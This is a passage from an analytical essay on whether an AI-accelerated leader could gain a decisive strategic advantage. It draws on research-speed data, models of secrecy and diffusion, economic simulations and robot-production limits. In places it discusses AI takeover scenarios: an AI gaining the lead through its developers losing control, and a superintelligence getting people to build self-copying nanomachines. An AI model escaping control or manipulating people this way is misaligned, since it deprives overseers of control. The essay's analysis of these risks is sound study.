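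The estimates of r attribute all progress to researchers, even though computing power for experiments was growing at the same time. Erdil and Barnett point out that in AI both software efficiency and experimental computing power have been growing three- to fourfold a year. If much of the progress came from the experiments, a larger number of AI researchers sharing the same chips would achieve less than r suggests. Eth and Davidson accept that limited computing power and months-long training runs would slow the loop, but they expect more efficient software to reduce the computing power and time that experiments and training runs need.

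The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that the idea of self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people depends on implausible assumptions about growth. A claim so far outside past experience needs very strong evidence, and the history of technology gives reasons to doubt it. Good ideas get harder to find. Doubling chip density at the same rate took 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process even when every other part is speeding up, and physical resources eventually run short. Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, since exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance.

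Thorstad is right that defenders of an intelligence explosion carry the burden of proof. But the premise about technology assumes less than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario includes no self-improvement loop, and their equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A very large number of AIs about as good as today's best researchers could speed up technology a great deal, even if none were orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because it applies to ordinary laboratories as much as to self-improving AI.

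### AI companies as a test case

AI companies were the first to use large amounts of AI research effort, so their own progress offers some evidence on how much it helps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Computing power for training had not been growing any faster, so it could not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but regarded that number as very uncertain and thought overall progress could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before.

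Outsiders can't check much of this. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The benchmark index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in messier work. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

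A doubling is a large effect for AI that still works mainly as an assistant, but it is far smaller than the effect staff reported in their own work. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but even if the true figure was half that, most of the individual gain did not increase the company's overall pace.

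An earlier METR analysis helps explain how that could happen. Anthropic had reported that its researchers were producing eight times as much code as before, and in a July note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa worked out what this implied about their overall productivity. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, and coding had taken up half of the researchers' time, even instant coding could not have more than doubled the amount of code they produced. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that the rest of the job is not a strict bottleneck. If code and other work were still strongly complementary (an elasticity below about 0.5), coding would have to be at least 23 times faster, and researchers would be about 2.75 times as productive overall. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agreed with the assumptions, but the calculation shows that a worthwhile speed-up is possible even with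 an elasticity lower than the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing.

If experiments are the bottleneck, it matters how much a researcher can learn from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight AI research problems. The model under test chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate AI did all the programming so that coding skill could not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

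The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert. Efficiency by this measure had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. These results directly support MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that abundant thinking would make scarce experiments more productive.

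Other results from the same study point to a slower trend. The models' final scores, regardless of how quickly the models reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two of the models, which is closer to the conditions of most real research, efficiency fell by roughly half, although with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 solutions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' solutions did either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

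AI also made less progress where people had already found the easy improvements. Through 82 successive improvements, volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR then had six AI models try to improve the result, with up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. Stronger models have come out since, but the small gains are what one would expect if ideas get harder to find for AI as well.

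### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI research needs computers for its experiments, but mathematics doesn't need experiments, so an AI can state a problem, look for a proof and check it entirely on a computer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives two examples of recent progress in mathematics. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems, and in October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The second example is a public table of the largest known networks of 126 types. Contributors set 192 new records in roughly the first nine months of 2026, changing 80 of the 126 entries. The table's history is incomplete and nobody has shown that AI caused the increase, although the timing is consistent with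 that explanation.

Medicine is a useful contrast because AI companies have invested heavily in it too. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* notes that OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in a single day, while Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-out, had 17 candidate molecules still under development. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since a drug is worth far more than most theorems, but they do show how much longer a result takes when it has to work in a human body. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 life-science industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting and 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab.

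DeBardeleben argues that if reasoning became easy and abundant, hypotheses would multiply much faster than laboratories could test them. He accepts, up to a point, that AI should also make testing cheaper, since choosing and interpreting tests takes thought. Better reasoning can extract more from existing data and rule out many candidates before they reach a laboratory, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has made, and some facilities can operate for only so many hours. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first, and that other fields will follow as the bottlenecks in checking results are removed.

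Weapons research falls in between. AI can develop software for coordinating drones or analysing sensor data mostly on computers, with some field trials. New materials, engines and biological agents need much more physical testing, even before mass production begins. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on tests. If AI cut the thinking time to nothing, the project would finish twice as fast. If AI also got 2.3 times as much out of each hour of testing, as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, the project would finish 4.6 times as fast. At that pace, a technology 20 to 50 ordinary years away would take about four to eleven years, roughly twice as long as at the tenfold pace. A leader could go faster by running more tests at once, but it would need more laboratories and test ranges, which take time to build.

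## Whether the leader can stay ahead

A leader working at ten times the old pace would still need two to five years to reach the technologies that Pimpale expects to be decisive. In that time, its rivals could copy its inventions, steal them, or develop the same technologies independently. In the toy model, each of these raises the follower's rate of progress, F, towards the leader's rate, L. If the follower moves 90% as fast as the leader and both start from the same point, the lead never exceeds a tenth of the headroom, no matter how fast they both go.

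### Leading by keeping secrets

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), against a common objection, that one project could become dominant without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. He accepted for the sake of argument Paul Christiano's expectation that advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many projects advancing together. Even so, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

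In Kokotajlo's model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use everything anyone has published, plus its own secrets. Suppose a hundred open projects publish 500 discoveries a year between them, while one secretive project makes 10 and another makes 8. After a year, each open project can use 500 discoveries, the first secretive project can use 510, and the second can use 508. The first secretive project leads the world although it made less than 2% of the discoveries, and its lead over the second grows by two a year. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the lead grows even faster.

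The leader can stay ahead only while its discoveries stay secret. Kokotajlo claims that research would speed up much more than leaks and successful spying, which depend on people, companies and governments that would stay much as they are now. If research ran ten times faster and secrets escaped at the old rate, the leader would make about ten times as many discoveries between leaks. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thinks secrets escape much more easily from a whole economy than from an AI project.

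The Soviet example is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Spies could supply designs for a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and find uranium. A stolen AI model is the finished product, and a thief with enough chips can run it almost at once. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level scale of cybersecurity. A company at the top level can hold off a well-resourced state that has made it a priority target. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and quick fixes are very unlikely to raise them to level four or five within months. A rival that can't steal a model can still train its own on the answers the leader's model gives to customers, a technique called distillation. AI might improve the companies' defences, but nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

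Secrecy also costs money. Christiano argued that a company lets others use its inventions because they pay for them, and that it spends the money on inventing more. A project that refuses to sell has less to spend on computing power than its competitors and falls behind them. Kokotajlo replied that AI projects can go for years without a profit, as DeepMind had by 2019, when it was losing about a billion dollars a year. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued that if AI were driving such fast growth, AI research would probably absorb at least a tenth of the world's output, which even Google could not fund without some short-term profit.

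Dai also suggested avoiding the problem by selling the use of an AI without handing over the software, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies now work this way. It brings in money and protects the design, but it also gives rivals the answers they need for distillation. Kokotajlo conceded that a project that sold nothing would lose ground in a booming economy, because investors who could fund it one year would be comparatively poor the next. He thought a government could avoid this by taxing the whole AI industry and spending the proceeds on its own secret project.

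The followers could also pool their research and keep it from the leader. Kokotajlo expected such coalitions to be harder to form than a trade embargo, since AI progress comes largely from a few gifted people talking face to face. That reason would matter much less once AI did the research.

### The step that failed

Within a few months, Kokotajlo found a mistake that none of his critics seemed to have noticed. He explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), which restates the argument as a series of steps. The mistake is in the fifth step, the claim that a project with a lead of between about four months and three years has a reasonable chance of keeping it for a few years while everything speeds up.

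Kokotajlo had mixed up two measures of a lead: the number of ideas only the leader has, and the time the follower would need to catch up. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the follower works through the same number of ideas in a tenth of the time. A one-year lead then shrinks to about five weeks, unless the leader's stock of secret ideas also grows tenfold.

He compares the two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

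The mistake is easier to see if we measure progress in ordinary years, meaning years of research at the old pace. Suppose the leader starts one ordinary year ahead and everyone's research then speeds up tenfold. Each calendar year, both parties gain 9 ordinary years of progress from published work, the leader gains another 1 from its secret research, and the follower gains another 0.9 from its own. After three calendar years the lead has grown from 1 ordinary year to 1.3, but the follower could now cover that distance in about seven weeks. Kokotajlo had assumed that conquering the world would take a lead of about 30 ordinary years, and this leader is hardly any closer to that.

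In this model, the leader's prospects depend on how much of the world's research it does itself and keeps secret. If its share is 30% and everyone else publishes, then at a tenfold pace the leader advances ten ordinary years per calendar year and the others advance seven. Its lead grows by three ordinary years per calendar year until it peaks at 30% of the headroom. Kokotajlo still thought that a company starting with 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably gain a decisive advantage. Its lead would reach 30 ordinary years within a year at a hundredfold pace, but would take a decade to do so at a tenfold pace, unless its secrets also increased its share of the research. Both cases require at least 100 ordinary years of remaining headroom.

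Few companies could do that much of the world's research, but a large state might. Christiano disputed the argument as it applied to companies but agreed that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also pull away by growing faster than everyone else. Large economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years, so two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same ratio of output. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI could change this once it can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. Davidson notes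 that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth so much. He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The equation makes a country's growth rate proportional to its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If two countries start with outputs of 100 and 80, and k is 0.0005, the larger at first grows by 5% a year and the smaller by 4%.

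| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 200 | 133 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 400 | 200 | 2 |
| 19 | 2,000 | 333 | 6 |

The larger country's output would become infinite in year 20, so actual growth would have to slow before then. The smaller country stays exactly five years behind, reaching 100 in year 5 and 2,000 in year 24. As with Kokotajlo's cars when there is no wind, the constant delay produces a growing gap in output, but only if neither country's growth depends on the other's.

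In reality, countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

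No country can make everything it needs. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML has learned about making chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. He doubts that this would stop a determined leader, because the loss would be brief if output were doubling every year or faster. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

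Davidson thinks diffusion is a much more serious obstacle. Copying is easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for long periods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of performance against computing power, and he thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Foreign buyers can also take chips, phones and robots apart to see how they work.

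The leader would also gain a lot by sharing its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to put them to use. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. Deals like this would make the United States richer while narrowing its lead. To prevent them, its government would have to ban many profitable sales, against the wishes of its companies and trading partners.

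Another objection is that if 51 of 100 equal parties joined together and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of being dropped might stop parties from joining in the first place. Davidson gives this less weight, since a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. The most likely candidate is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips, though a small group that seized power and ran the state with obedient AIs might also do it. Even then, the leader's growth would eventually reach the limits of technology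 and others would catch up, unless the leader had already claimed most of the solar system's energy and materials. He thinks a single company is less likely to succeed, although it would be better than a country at refusing sales that help its rivals.

If Davidson is right, keeping the lead depends heavily on politics. Large states routinely use export bans, customs inspections and agreements with allies, but neither an AI company nor an AI acting alone can. Either would have to rely on keeping its own secrets.

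### When a lead reinforces itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), models when a lead would grow or fade. It tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and the hardware they have to run it. Left alone, most gaps close as the follower copies and invests. But better AI leads to wider deployment, which provides experience to improve the AI and extra income to pay for more hardware.

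The lead grows if quality and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough to outweigh the forces closing the gaps. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the gaps in quality and deployment would each close by 20% a year if they didn't affect each other. In Sytsma's equations, the lead grows if β × ρ is greater than 0.2 × 0.2, where β is the strength of the effect of deployment on quality and ρ is the strength of the reverse effect. The lead fades if both strengths are 0.1 but keeps growing if both are 0.3, even though neither gap would last by itself. When hardware is scarce, a similar loop can occur in which the leader earns more, buys more chips and learns more from using them. A lead can also grow because better AI speeds up AI research directly, as in an intelligence explosion.

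Nobody knows how strong these effects would be, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to differences in productivity either quickly or slowly. Sytsma counted how often the lead faded, how often it grew, and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

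| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
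| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs and reached 100-fold in about half. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the runs where the lead grew more slowly, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the values he drew at random. One of those values sets how the gap in AI quality affects its own growth. It ranged evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and in his equations any positive value makes the lead grow, so about five runs in eight were certain to diverge whatever the other values were. To get the upper limit of 0.50, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the speed-up from automated AI research would remain as a lasting advantage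 after rivals had copied what they could. People disagree about how much of an advantage survives copying, and the model can't settle that because it assumes an answer.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% involved self-reinforcing AI progress. In nearly all the others, the leader pulled ahead by reinvesting its income in hardware. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives median times of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years with reinvestment. On these figures, self-reinforcing AI progress is by far the most likely source of an extreme economic lead, but even that would usually take about a decade.

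Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich as it was. A strong campaign to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of those with it. Limiting where the leader could deploy its AI prevented the gap in 19% and 1% of those runs, respectively. Weaker measures taken early generally worked better than stronger ones taken late.

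The model covers only income, not alliances or war. A follower that watched its position worsen for ten years might do more than restrict trade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that face permanent domination to consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centres, which could halt AI development at a site almost immediately. Today, nobody can reliably stop a well-resourced state from carrying out such attacks.

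An intelligence explosion might give the leader a large advantage before its rivals could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid development would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a state that has lost control of its AI no longer holds the advantage. This is a reason to doubt that a government would end up dominant, but it doesn't rule out a takeover by AI, because an AI trying to take over would gain the lead through that loss of control.

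### How far apart AI developers are

In late 2026, the best AI models that anyone could download, called "open-weight" models, were about three months behind the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the delay by finding when a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. According to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the leading open-weight model on 3 December was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Most major open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out.

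Other estimates for the year are similar. In May, Epoch AI reported that the lag on its index of many benchmarks had averaged four months since January. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a September report in which Mozilla estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models could complete.

The lag may be longer in practice. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public but eight to ten months where they were private, possibly because developers can prepare their models for public tests. The lag is also somewhat longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for a takeover than what most benchmarks measure. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models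 on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

People disagree about how much of this catching up comes from copying. In July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were illicitly distilling American models. It also hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The newsletter Interconnects argued that distillation had contributed relatively little to Kimi K3 and that Chinese companies are very good at building models, with far fewer resources. If that is right, perfect security would lengthen the American lead only modestly.

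None of these figures measures a lead in weapons or factories. A country three months behind in AI could be ahead in submarines, or decades behind. The figures also only roughly measure one AI company's lead over its nearest rival. That lead may be shorter, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had closed models that outscored Kimi K3 when it came out. It may be longer, because companies use some of their best models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic's staff were doing when METR polled them.

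Today's three-month lag would probably shrink if everyone sped up together. It would stay at three months only if the leader's own secret research produced most of its progress. Multiplying today's lag by a future speed-up therefore repeats Kokotajlo's mistake. That calculation would make three months at a hundred times the old pace worth 25 ordinary years, close to the 30 he had in mind.

So far, the lag has not shrunk much. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. If the whole frontier has sped up as much, a three-month lag now represents about twice as much progress as it used to, but that is still a very small lead by the standards of the takeover argument.

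A rival with a model only three months old has an AI researcher nearly as good as the leader's, but it may not have enough chips to run many copies. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla says the model is open but most people who have it can't run it. A large company or a state can afford that many chips, but matching the leader's research effort would take vastly more.

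MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation gives a rough idea of how much chips matter. With λ at 0.75, a follower with the same AI as the leader but half as many chips would progress about 59% as fast, and one with a tenth as many would progress about 18% as fast. If these ratios held and neither side learned from the other, the lead would peak at about 41% of the headroom in the first case and 82% in the second. Copying would reduce both figures, and so would the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, which slows the leader more. Even so, a leader that owned most of the world's chips could get much further ahead than one whose only advantage was an AI model a few months newer.

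## From designs to working machines

When a leader first invents better weapons than anyone else, it has only designs. The fourth premise is that it could build enough working machines from those designs to matter before its lead ran out.

Suppose the design is for a new kind of military drone. Before its owner has a usable fleet, somebody has to:

- obtain the materials and parts, some of which may have no supplier
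- make the tools that shape and assemble them
- build prototypes, test them and correct the faults
- build or convert factories and supply them with power
- train the people, or the robots, that will run the factories and maintain the drones

Research skill helps with all of this. An AI could choose a design that uses ordinary motors and batteries, or find faults in simulation before anyone built the machine. A leader in a hurry might do better with a mediocre weapon that existing factories can make than with an excellent one that needs a new industry.

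### The Manhattan Project as an industrial effort

The American atomic bomb shows how wide the gap between design and production can be. The National Park Service dates the project's official start to 13 August 1942, just under three years before the first test. By the end it had employed more than 130,000 people. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* reproduces the breakdown in the official history, which covers 1942 to 1945:

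| Item | Cost ($ million) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Los Alamos and all the other research accounted for about 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost. The workforce was similarly skewed toward production. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, about 75,000 people lived at Oak Ridge, which supplied the uranium, by 1945, and 6,000 lived at Los Alamos. The uranium bomb, one of two designs, was complete except for its uranium by May 1945, and Oak Ridge took until July to supply enough.

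These shares probably understate what better thinking could have saved. The project built several kinds of enrichment plant at once because nobody knew which would work. Had planners known, they could have skipped some of them, but they would still have needed at least one enormous plant. The bomb is also an extreme case because its material was exceptionally hard to make.

Other wartime industries grew quickly, but they also took years to scale up. Denain and Rivière (2026) compared several in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* American output of fighter aircraft grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to go from almost nothing to a full industry, with government funding. In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

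### The industrial explosion

People did the work in all these cases, and a country can't manufacture more workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI and dextrous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour. Robots would extract materials, make parts, and build more robots, factories, power stations and chips, so each round of growth would supply the labour for the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion. They estimate from current rates of factory and robot production that output could double every few years or even every few months. They also expect robots to get much cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production. If the price of robots did the same, a 100,000-fold increase in total production would cut it by 97.5%.

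Davidson's Forethought essay on outgrowing the world suggests that physical infrastructure might double in weeks near the limits of technology, though this is a guess about machines nobody has designed. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a slower estimate based on better data. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment each held. He calculated how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and as much output as possible was reinvested. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If only half of output were reinvested, doubling would take 20 months. Binder assumes no new technology, so growth might be faster if an AI also invented better production methods.

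However, the calculation starts from an economy already full of robots that can do every industrial job. Binder expects the transition to be slower. He expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He thinks a few jobs that robots couldn't do would cause little delay. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Having workers to reassign helps a country with a large workforce much more than it helps a company, or an AI that employs nobody.

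Starting capacity also matters. A company with a thousandth of a rival's industrial capacity would need ten doublings to match it, even if the rival didn't grow. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month. A large state could start roughly level with its rivals.

### The steps that still need people

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human labour, and eventually they manufacture things with atomic precision. People would therefore have to build the first generation of capable robots, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that stage to be fairly gradual.

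Denain and Rivière estimate how long it might take with ordinary managers and engineers in charge and no help from the robots. At best, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

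The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, the world could produce about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The world has more than three billion human workers, so even the higher range would replace only a small part of the workforce each year.

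A very capable AI would probably beat these estimates. It could design robots that needed fewer reducers, or teach clumsy robots to do delicate work, as better software has already done with simple grippers. But unless it found a way to avoid building factories, it would need at least several months to produce the first extra robot, and more time to multiply them.

### Robots in late 2026

An industrial explosion can't begin until robots can do most of the work in factories, and in late 2026 they can't. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, including more than 600,000 installed that year. Most are arms that repeat programmed movements. Humanoid robots might take over jobs designed for people, but Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 of them in 2025.

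In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou under the slogan "robots making robots". Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) puts its planned capacity at 10,000 humanoids a year. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie*, UBTech's own robots unload components, stack them on pallets and carry them around the building. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) reports that people still work there and that UBTech has not disclosed how much the robots do on their own. The factory is an early step towards self-copying machines, but it also depends on outside suppliers for parts.

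Humanoid robots are slow, but that alone wouldn't prevent an industrial explosion. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that UBTech told the Financial Times its Walker S2 achieved 30% to 50% of a human worker's productivity, and that the company was aiming for 80% by 2027. A robot working around the clock at 40% of human speed would do about 67 hours' worth of human work a week, minus time lost to breakdowns.

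The narrow range of jobs humanoids can do is a bigger obstacle. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* describes an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a Figure 02 humanoid loaded 90,000 metal parts. It performed the same operation throughout, in a space people had prepared for it. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that humanoids at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. It also predicts that welding, painting and wiring in car factories will remain beyond humanoids for at least eight years.

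That forecast may be far too cautious, because general AI models have recently become much better at controlling robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by the Grid Robotics group, compares two generations of models on the same simulated tasks with the same controls. The older model succeeded 0.88% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time. Astra reached 94% on one narrower set of tasks with a trained robot-control program, but the best models reached only 17% to 23% on three broader tests, which included exploring kitchens and moving through houses.

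Many simulations also pause while the model computes its next action. When researchers let the simulated world keep moving on a set of difficult routes, the rate of safe success for eight models fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. In one test, a real robot took about 100 times as long as a person to do tasks, mostly because the model was slow to choose its actions. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra could do some basic tasks on real robots without special training, but it knocked things over and had trouble with precise or continuous movements.

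One way around the delay is to have AI write the robot's program in advance. In *RESET* (2026), an AI developed programs through repeated practice in simulation, and researchers then ran them unchanged on four physical robots. The programs succeeded in 223 of 280 trials without human intervention, a promising result for short tasks on a table. Running a factory would require robots to manage a series of interdependent jobs with shared resources and deadlines, and to fill a role for days at a time. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, no existing benchmark tests either ability.

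### Nanotechnology as a shortcut

Advanced nanotechnology might make most of this industry unnecessary. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that machines the size of large molecules could build products, including copies of themselves, with atomic precision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has described scenarios in which a superintelligence designs such machines, gets people to make the first components, and soon no longer needs factories or human workers. If this were possible, a leader could go from a design to mass production very quickly and with few visible signs.

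Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves. People disagree about whether engineers could build much more powerful versions, and whether an AI could design them with very few experiments.

One argument that an AI could rely on reasoning more than experiment is based on physics. Scientists already know the laws that govern atoms and electrons in ordinary matter, so an AI could in principle calculate how a molecular machine would behave before anyone built it. Yudkowsky also believes that people learn far less from their observations than they could. In a 2008 essay, he claimed that a superintelligence could come up with general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three video frames of a falling apple. AI has already replaced some slow laboratory work, such as determining the shapes of many proteins.

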